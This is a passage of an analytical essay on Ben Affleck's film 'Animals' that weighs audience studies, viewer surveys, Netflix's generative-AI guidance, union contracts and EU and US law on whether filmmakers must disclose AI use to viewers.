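The best evidence for Affleck's argument comes from an eye-tracking experiment. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded where 40 adults looked in five-second clips, such as a leopard in the snow or a lit match going into a glass of water. Half the clips were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 had generated the other half from a written description and a frame of the real video.

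Each person first watched 20 clips normally and described each one in a sentence. After a break, they watched 20 more and tried to work out which ones were AI.

When people were searching for AI, their eyes rested more briefly on each spot in the generated clips and jumped further between spots. In one clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while an AI error turns a single stick on a rotating device into two. People watching normally looked mainly at the balloon, while those searching for AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the faulty stick.

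This is pretty much what Affleck is afraid of. A viewer checking the skyline for mistakes may miss the look on Kerry Washington's face.

The experiment also suggests that AI does little to distract people who don't notice it. People looked at real and AI-generated clips in almost the same way. Their eye movements depended more on whether they believed a clip was real.

However, the researchers go too far when they conclude that "mere awareness" of AI may turn watching into a search for errors, because they told participants to search. A viewer who has read one headline about Affleck has no such task and might forget about AI within minutes. All participants also watched normally first and searched second, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference. The researchers didn't measure enjoyment, and they left identifiable people out of the clips, even though audiences mostly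 watch people in a drama.

The hunters were right only 66.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and they mistook roughly a third of the real clips for AI. If viewers of *Animals* are about as accurate, a general disclosure would lead them to suspect a lot of ordinary footage.

### Do AI labels make people enjoy things less?

Telling audiences that AI was used often does spoil a work for them, but the effect varies a lot with the type of work, and it doesn't appear in some of the studies closest to film.

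The most relevant evidence on immersion is about music. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes played people instrumental clips and asked whether they had imagined a story while listening. According to Music Business Worldwide, 399 Americans took part across two studies. In the second, the researchers used music by human composers and by AI, and labelled some of each as human and some as AI.

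Listeners imagined a story roughly 57% of the time when the label named a human composer and roughly 50% of the time when it named AI. The piece's actual composer made no detectable difference. The gap is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the listeners who would have imagined a story still did under the AI label. A film also supplies its own story, so viewers depend less on their imagination than these listeners did. Still, this is decent evidence that a label can affect how absorbed people become, as well as how highly they rate the work.

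Other studies have measured ratings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which 565 people saw identical paintings with different labels. They rated those labelled AI-generated lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. *The authenticity penalty* (2026) summarises 16 experiments on creative writing, in which readers marked down the same work when they believed AI was involved. The researchers tried several ways to remove this penalty, but it persisted. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

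Crosby and McKenzie (2025), in *The reel deal?*, got a different result for film pitches. In a randomised experiment with 500 people, they found no discernible bias against AI-generated synopses, which included the AI's choice of director and cast. *The Oscars Have Rolled Out the Red Carpet for Generative AI*, their article about the study, explains that participants rated how much they expected to enjoy each film and how likely they were to watch it. This evidence is at least about films, but participants only read synopses, so it doesn't show whether disclosure would break the illusion for someone watching a film.

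Adverts are closer to films in that people watch them as finished video. The research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on 900 Americans, and TV Technology's *Study* reports that none lowered any measure of an ad's performance. But ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* gives the share of people who enjoyed the ad as 63% with no label, about 70% with a text label and 56% with an icon.

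If the firm divided the 900 people evenly among four label groups and one group without a label, each group had about 180 people, few enough that gaps of seven percentage points can easily arise by chance. The test therefore doesn't show that text labels make ads better or that icons make them worse. It rules out a large loss of enjoyment from labels, but it could have missed a small one. Few people are deeply absorbed in ads to begin with, so the results may not apply to films.

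*How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, another video experiment, used a short film made with OpenAI's Sora to explain a time-management method. Adding an AI label made the film seem less authentic to viewers. That effect has little to do with immersion, and a viewer who finds an instructional video less authentic can still learn the method from it.

In nearly all of these studies, participants were told that AI made the whole work, or were left to assume it. "AI composed this music" is a much bigger claim than "AI fixed the light in nine shots". The penalty for the second is probably smaller, but these experiments don't measure it.

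A better test would show people the same film scene with different labels. The Reality Bending Lab has designed a similar study, in which people watch silent clips by human filmmakers, each labelled as made by either AI or a human, and rate how beautiful and emotional each clip is. Some participants work in the media industry, so the researchers can check whether professionals react differently. To test Affleck's argument properly, they would need to add a label for partial AI use and a group that gets the same information only after watching.

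### What do viewers say they want?

Most viewers say they want to know when AI is used. Hub's survey has the clearest figures, and NewscastStudio's *Hub study finds growing comfort with AI tools* (2026) reports it in more detail. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026) adds a National Research Group survey of video game players on how much detail they want. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) covers which uses people find acceptable, and TVBEurope reports on a separate Hub survey about ways of informing viewers.

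| Survey | People | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, November 2025 | 2,500 Americans aged 16 to 74 | Should companies disclose the use of AI in making content? | Always: 72%. Only for a major role: 21%. Not necessary: 7% |
| National Research Group, in Luminate's August 2026 summary | US gamers | How much should developers disclose? | Where they used AI: 49%. A general statement: 31%. Only major features: 17%. Nothing: 3% |
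| YouGov, 2 to 5 October 2025 | 1,106 US adults | Is it acceptable for filmmakers to use AI in these ways? | Visual effects: 61% yes, 21% no. Editing: 45% yes, 34% no. De-aging an actor: 38% yes, 40% no. An AI character in a human role: 18% yes, 65% no |
| Hub, reported by TVBEurope | Consumers | How should platforms inform viewers about AI? | Clear labels: a majority. An easy way to check: 26%. No need: 6% |

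Hub's question seems to have been very broad. According to Advanced Television, it covered AI used "in any way" to make what people are watching. Taken literally, that includes software that removes wind noise from a recording, so nearly every new film would need a label. Many of the 72% may have been imagining more dramatic uses of AI.

The surveys also didn't mention any downside to disclosure. Fewer people would probably have agreed if Hub had asked whether they would want to know before watching even if it might distract them from the story. Hub's question doesn't distinguish between a warning before the film and a line in the credits, so someone could want full disclosure and still agree with Affleck about the timing.

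Only the gamers chose between general and itemised disclosure, and more of them wanted to know where AI was used. Film viewers may feel differently. Gamers are used to reading patch notes and arguing about technical details, and a game doesn't usually depend on hiding how it works.

A general disclosure leaves many viewers unsatisfied because their opinion of AI depends on how it is used. YouGov found that most Americans accept AI for visual effects and most reject an AI character in a human role. Someone who holds both views learns almost nothing useful from hearing that a film contains AI. Saying that AI was used "mostly in post-production" doesn't help much either, because that could cover effects, editing and de-aging, and respondents answered quite differently about each.

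Viewers may want to know about a film's AI use and still plan to watch it, just as shoppers want ingredients listed on food they will buy anyway. TheWrap reports that in National Research Group's findings on various kinds of entertainment, the largest group of respondents generally said AI wouldn't change their interest.

### Protecting viewers or avoiding a penalty?

A director might keep quiet about using AI to protect the audience's enjoyment, or because people think less of films that use it. Most of the experiments can't separate these two effects, since viewers could give a low rating either because knowing about the AI distracted them or because they disapproved of it.

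The difference matters ethically. Suppose a woman would enjoy a rally scene less if she knew that AI had generated the crowd. She benefits from not knowing if she would otherwise keep inspecting the faces. But if she would enjoy it less because she thinks the production should have hired extras, the filmmakers are withholding information she would have used to decide whether to watch.

Plenty of people would pay more for a handmade table than for an identical one from a factory, and they aren't making a mistake, because they care about how it was made. So the second reaction isn't necessarily a prejudice, even though people mark down identical paintings when the label changes.

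There is good evidence that fear of a penalty has influenced the industry. In 2024 Variety VIP+ reported that studios had avoided disclosing their use of AI because of the threat of backlash. The horror film *Late Night With the Devil* had faced a boycott after its directors disclosed that the production had used AI for three still images. Disclosing so few images would have done little to spoil the film's illusion.

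*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) describes this incentive with a simple economic model of online creators. Viewers value a work at v if they don't know it involved AI, and at a fraction f of that if they do. If the creator hid the AI use and the platform detected it, a trust penalty k lowers the value further, to f × k × v.

As an invented example, suppose a film is worth 100 to a viewer, f is 0.8 and k is 0.5. A director who discloses the AI gets 80, while one who hides it gets 100 if nobody finds out and 40 if somebody does. Hiding it gives a higher average only if the chance of discovery is below one in three.

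Affleck's use of AI was likely to be discovered. He had sold an AI company to the studio releasing his film, so people were going to ask, and a member of the crew could have talked. In his position, even a director who cared only about his reputation would probably have admitted to using AI. Such a director might also have kept the details vague, since viewers can't mark down a particular shot for using AI if they don't know that it did. So Affleck's behaviour at Screentime fits both motives.

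A director who says nothing about using AI may also benefit from the link between liking an image and believing that a human made it. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 11,123 people took an online test with 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. They judged whether a human had made each one and picked a favourite. For all 50 pictures, people who liked the picture were more likely to believe that a human had made it. Even the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI-generated favourite 47% of the time, and they were especially likely to think that a person had made it.

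The test can't show whether people like a picture because they credit a human, or credit a human because they like it. It also used still pictures, and its participants chose to take part. But if film viewers are similar, those who admire an AI-generated view of Los Angeles will tend to credit a person for it. Affleck's general disclosure corrects this a little for viewers who heard about it.

Openness may reduce the penalty too. The law firm Bird & Bird argues that the films in earlier rows hadn't disclosed their AI use beforehand, while recent awards contenders were open from the start. One contender, *All Heart*, used a closed model trained only on the filmmakers' own artwork. These cases are weak evidence that openness reduces trouble, though, because filmmakers whose AI use is least objectionable are also the most willing to disclose it.

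The two motives are easiest to tell apart by what a director does after the release. A list of AI shots can't distract people from a film they have already seen, but it can still lower their opinion of it. If Affleck only wants to protect the illusion, he has little reason to withhold a full list from people who have finished *Animals*. His release-day interview may already have given them part of it.

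## Did any rule require Affleck or Netflix to tell viewers?

Probably no rule in the United States required Affleck or Netflix to tell viewers. In the European Union, the AI Act may have required a brief notice, depending on what the AI did. Most other rules on AI in films require a producer to tell only someone inside the industry, such as the studio or an actor.

If the makers of *Animals* followed Netflix's AI guidance, Netflix has a record of much of the AI use that Affleck hesitated to list on stage.

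### The studio

Netflix published guidance on generative AI for its production partners in August 2025. Partners must tell their Netflix contact about any planned use, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, which quotes the rules at length. For brainstorming, such as moodboards and reference images, telling Netflix is enough. Most other uses need permission, Broadcast reports.

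The guidance has five conditions:

1. The results don't copy material that the filmmakers have no right to use.
2. The tools don't store, reuse or train on the production's data.
3. The work happens in a secure environment where possible.
4. The generated material is temporary and stays out of the finished product.
5. The AI doesn't replace performances or union work without consent.

A partner who meets all five may only need to mention the plan to Netflix. Anyone who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of them has to ask Netflix first.

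The fourth condition matters most for *Animals*. Netflix requires written approval whenever generated material appears in the "final deliverables", meaning the film subscribers watch. That includes a generated skyline and, on a strict reading, even a patch of brick generated to fill the space where a stunt wire was erased. Affleck said that AI let the crew do things they couldn't otherwise have done, mostly in post-production, so he probably needed approval for at least some of that work. He wouldn't have needed it for software that only helped an editor find the right take.

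InterPositive's method also fails the second condition, because it trains a production-specific model on the dailies. The guidance sends partners who fail a condition to Netflix for a decision, so ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* is a bit too strong in calling such training "off-limits". Netflix presumably had no objection to its own tools after March 2026. But if Affleck used InterPositive on the film in the autumn of 2025, he should have told his Netflix contact about a company he had never mentioned in public.

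The guidance came out about four months after the shoot ended, so it can't have covered any AI that Affleck used in planning the film or on set. Netflix may have revised it since, and the contract for *Animals* may have had its own terms.

None of the published rules requires a notice to viewers. The guidance says audiences should be able to trust what they see and hear, but the rule attached to that principle is about fabrication, such as a fake news segment in which a real journalist delivers an invented statement. A thriller about a mayoral race could easily include news bulletins, but a bulletin with a fictional newsreader wouldn't break the rule.

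RedShark News' *Netflix Lays Down the GenAI Law* noted this gap at the time, asking whether Netflix would mention approved uses of AI in the credits or just keep them on file in case somebody complained. The question was relevant because critics had accused Netflix of using AI to manipulate photographs of a convicted murderer in the documentary *What Jennifer Did*, and Netflix had not commented.

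### The workers

Union contracts don't normally give viewers any rights. Hollywood's writers, actors and directors all agreed new four-year contracts with the studios in 2026. These were in force when *Animals* came out, but Affleck shot the film under the 2023 contracts, which probably govern most of the work on it. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* lists transparency among the unions' aims, but this means transparency towards their members.

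The Writers Guild of America says its contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 and keeps all the AI protections from 2023. One of them requires companies to disclose any AI-generated material they give to a writer, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. That rule has little to do with *Animals*, because Affleck co-wrote the script and the AI work he has described came mostly after the shoot.

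A new provision requires a company to notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work, including finished films as well as scripts, to train a commercial generative AI system. Training a model on footage from *Animals* seems close to that. But Netflix owns InterPositive and has no plans to sell its tools, so it may not need a licence and the system may not count as commercial. If that reading is right, a studio with its own AI division could train on its films without telling the writers.

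Members of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, approved their agreement with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reports. The agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

The SAG-AFTRA agreement's best-known AI term concerns "synthetic performers", generated people not based on any particular actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a statement that producers don't intend to use them in human roles unless they add "significant additional value". A RedShark News report describes the term as stricter, with producers having to demonstrate that value, and adds that union leaders expect an arbitration clause to limit synthetic performers to rare cases. No evidence has emerged that *Animals* contains any.

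The consent rules in the 2023 contract are more relevant. A producer needs an actor's permission to make a digital replica or substantially alter a performance, and has to describe the intended use in reasonable detail. If the crew changed Kerry Washington's acting in a way the contract covers, she should know about it, but neither she nor the producers would have to tell viewers. The contract also stops producers from using digital copies of extras to avoid hiring the required number.

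**Directors.** The Directors Guild of America's 2023 agreement requires employers to consult the director before using generative AI in a film's creative elements. The guild's 2026 memorandum sets out changes to that agreement rather than replacing it, so the duty presumably continues. It has very little effect here because Affleck was both the director and a producer, which put him on both sides of most of the consultation.

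Robert Elswit had no such right under any of these contracts, because IATSE bargains separately for camera crews.

### The Academy

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences doesn't require every film to disclose its use of AI, but it can ask a film's makers for more information about it. Under its rules for the 99th Oscars, which cover films released in 2026, AI tools neither help nor harm a film's chances, and voters consider how central a human was to the creative work. The Academy also tightened its rules this year so that actors can compete only for roles that humans demonstrably performed with their consent, and screenplays must have human authors.

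So the Academy could ask Affleck about what he was reluctant to discuss at Screentime, and he could answer in private. But this would only come up if Netflix entered *Animals* and one of its cinema runs met the Academy's requirements. The film has a 29% score on Rotten Tomatoes, so it isn't an obvious candidate for an expensive awards campaign.

### Viewers in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the only rule discussed here that might have required a notice to viewers of *Animals*. Its transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, about ten weeks before the film's release. They can apply to an American production because the Act also covers companies outside the EU when people inside it use the output of their AI systems.

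Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to ensure that the systems mark their output in a form that software can detect. Viewers wouldn't see such a mark. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. If this duty covers InterPositive's tools at all, their deadline probably hadn't passed when the film came out.

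Article 50(4) covers deepfakes, and the amendment didn't postpone it. It requires the "deployer", the person or company using the AI professionally, to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content. For *Animals*, the deployer could be the production company, an effects company or Netflix.

The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It covers AI-generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic. A generated view of Los Angeles resembles an existing place. If Evangelista was right about the establishing shots, the Act may have required a notice to European viewers, even though nobody's face was involved.

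The Act has a special rule for deepfakes in evidently artistic or fictional works, which implies that fiction can contain them. It is therefore a weak defense of the film that viewers know Mark Kimball and his run for mayor are invented. A better defense is that a dull shot of a skyline doesn't mislead anyone about anything important. A regulator might accept that, although the Act's definition of a deepfake doesn't require the deception to be important.

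The special rule for fiction is close to a compromise with Affleck. It still covers films, but it only requires disclosing that such content exists, in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A general line such as "This film contains images made or altered with AI" should therefore be enough, and it wouldn't reveal any of his tricks.

The timing requirement is stricter, since people must be clearly informed no later than when they first encounter the content. The safest place is the film's page on Netflix or its opening titles, because anyone reading the closing credits has already seen the shots. Affleck's answer at Screentime probably wouldn't count either, because a subscriber in France can't be expected to know what he said at a conference in Los Angeles.

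The duty most likely applies, because it is about what the audience learns and Europeans first saw the film after 2 August. The crew probably finished most of the AI work before that date, which could matter. Breaking the duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this shows that Netflix broke the law. *Animals* may contain nothing that counts as a deepfake, or Netflix may have shown European subscribers a notice that the press didn't report.

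### Viewers in the United States

No federal law requires a feature film to disclose its use of AI. Several AI laws in California and New York sound relevant but apply to other things.

| Law | What it requires | Why it doesn't give viewers of *Animals* a notice |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large public AI generators must mark their output and offer a detection tool | It covers generators with over a million monthly users, and exempts services that only offer films, television or games not made by users |
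| California's training data law | Developers must publish a summary of what they trained public generative systems on | It is about the AI system, not the films people make with it |
| California's digital replica laws | Contracts must describe a planned replica of an actor, and replicas of dead performers need permission | They can apply to films, but they protect performers and their heirs |
| New York's synthetic performer law | Adverts must disclose generated performers | It covers adverts, and largely exempts those for films |

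The New York law took effect in June 2026, two months before Affleck released the trailer. The law exempts a film's trailer if it uses a synthetic performer in the same way as the film. Even if Alexander's suspicion about the poster is right, the law wouldn't apply to it, because a synthetic performer has to be someone viewers can't identify, and the poster shows Kerry Washington.

California's training data law could still help indirectly. It probably doesn't cover InterPositive, whose tools are only for filmmakers who work with Netflix. But it may well cover the open models Affleck started from, if their developers offered them to Californians. Those developers would have to disclose in their summaries whether the training data included copyrighted material. If Affleck named the models, anyone could look for the summaries and compare them with his rule against training on other people's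 work.

Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has also required people who register a work to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and to exclude it from their claim. Registration is voluntary, but studios have a good reason to do it, because the owner of an American film normally has to apply for registration before suing someone for copying the film. If *Animals* contains generated footage, its registration might therefore include a short, vague disclosure. The Office's records are public, but hardly any viewer would think of looking there.

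### What does Netflix tell the public?

Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated 16 July, says that "in 2026" its creative partners had used generative AI workflows in roughly 300 titles, mostly in post-production. Netflix has not given a full list of these titles.

News reports disagree about the period. Fortune (2026) wrote "so far this year", which is the natural reading of the letter. Cartoon Brew's *Netflix Used GenAI Workflows On Nearly 300 Titles This Year So Far* narrowed it to the first half of the year, which is close enough. Outlook Respawn's *Netflix Says 300 Titles Used Generative AI in 2026* (2026) referred at one point to 300 titles *released* in 2026. That isn't in the letter, and the difference matters for *Animals* because a film in post-production in January and released in October could be in a count of titles that used AI, but not in a July count of titles already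 released.

The letter names *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States, but not *Animals*. That omission isn't evidence that *Animals* used no AI, because the letter also leaves out nearly all of the other titles. Netflix promoted its use of AI to investors with examples that included enhanced crowds, battle sequences and establishing shots, and two critics later suspected that establishing shots in Affleck's film were made with AI.

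The total is hard to interpret because the letter covers AI use at every stage, from early concepts to delivery. A series whose designer generated a few reference pictures with AI may count the same as one with an AI-generated battle scene.

Sung Q Lee, who runs production for Netflix in the Asia-Pacific region, repeated the figure at an industry panel during the Busan film festival. According to Netflix's festival schedule, the panel was on 10 October, the day after *Animals* came out. Lee said productions were using AI in planning shots, production design, set dressing, editing and visual effects, but he did not list the titles.

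The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*, which relied on The Hollywood Reporter's account, says the 300 titles appeared over "the past few years". This conflicts with the letter. Lee was most likely repeating the July number, and the period probably changed in the retelling. The article also says he "let slip" how far AI had spread, which is unfair because Netflix had published the same number three months earlier.

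Still, it is reasonable to complain that Netflix published it in a shareholder letter, which is for people deciding whether to own the stock. A subscriber can't tell from a total of 300 whether a particular film used AI.

### A relit shot and an altered performance

Suppose an actress in a film like *Animals* calmly says she will pay the ransom. In one version of the scene, the director uses AI to brighten the dark side of her face. In another, the director uses it to fill her eyes with tears and make her voice shake. The table assumes these shots are in the finished film.

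| Who might have to know? | Relit face | Added tears and shaking voice |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Yes, with written approval | Yes, with written approval and proof of her consent |
| The actress | Probably not | Yes, and she has to agree |
| The Academy | Only if it asks | Only if it asks, though it would have more reason to |
| Viewers in the EU | Probably not | Probably, through a general notice |
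| Viewers in the US | No | No |

The actors' contract treats the two shots differently because of an exception for ordinary post-production. Producers don't need new consent if the performance stays substantially as the actor gave it, and the exception covers jobs such as continuity, clarity and adding visual effects. Brightening a cheek clearly falls within the exception, but adding tears the actor never cried does not.

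Netflix's guidance is less clear-cut. The company tells partners to be careful with changes that affect a performance's "emotional tone, delivery, or intent", and warns that even subtle edits can cause trouble. Cineuropa reports that significant alterations require documented consent. The tears are a significant alteration. The brighter face might be one too, because lighting affects emotional tone even when the actress's work is untouched, so a cautious producer would ask for her consent.

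The EU rule is hardest to apply to the relit face. Article 50(2) exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in, but Article 50(4), on deepfakes, has no such exemption. Under a very literal reading, the relit shot is a manipulated video of a real person that looks authentic. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, because a large share of new films would then need a notice from which viewers would learn almost nothing. The tears are a much stronger case for disclosure, because viewers would believe they were watching something the actress did.

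Even then, the notice could be a single sentence covering the whole film, with no mention of the actress, the scene or the tears.

If the altered face were Affleck's own, the only party he would clearly have to tell outside the EU is Netflix.
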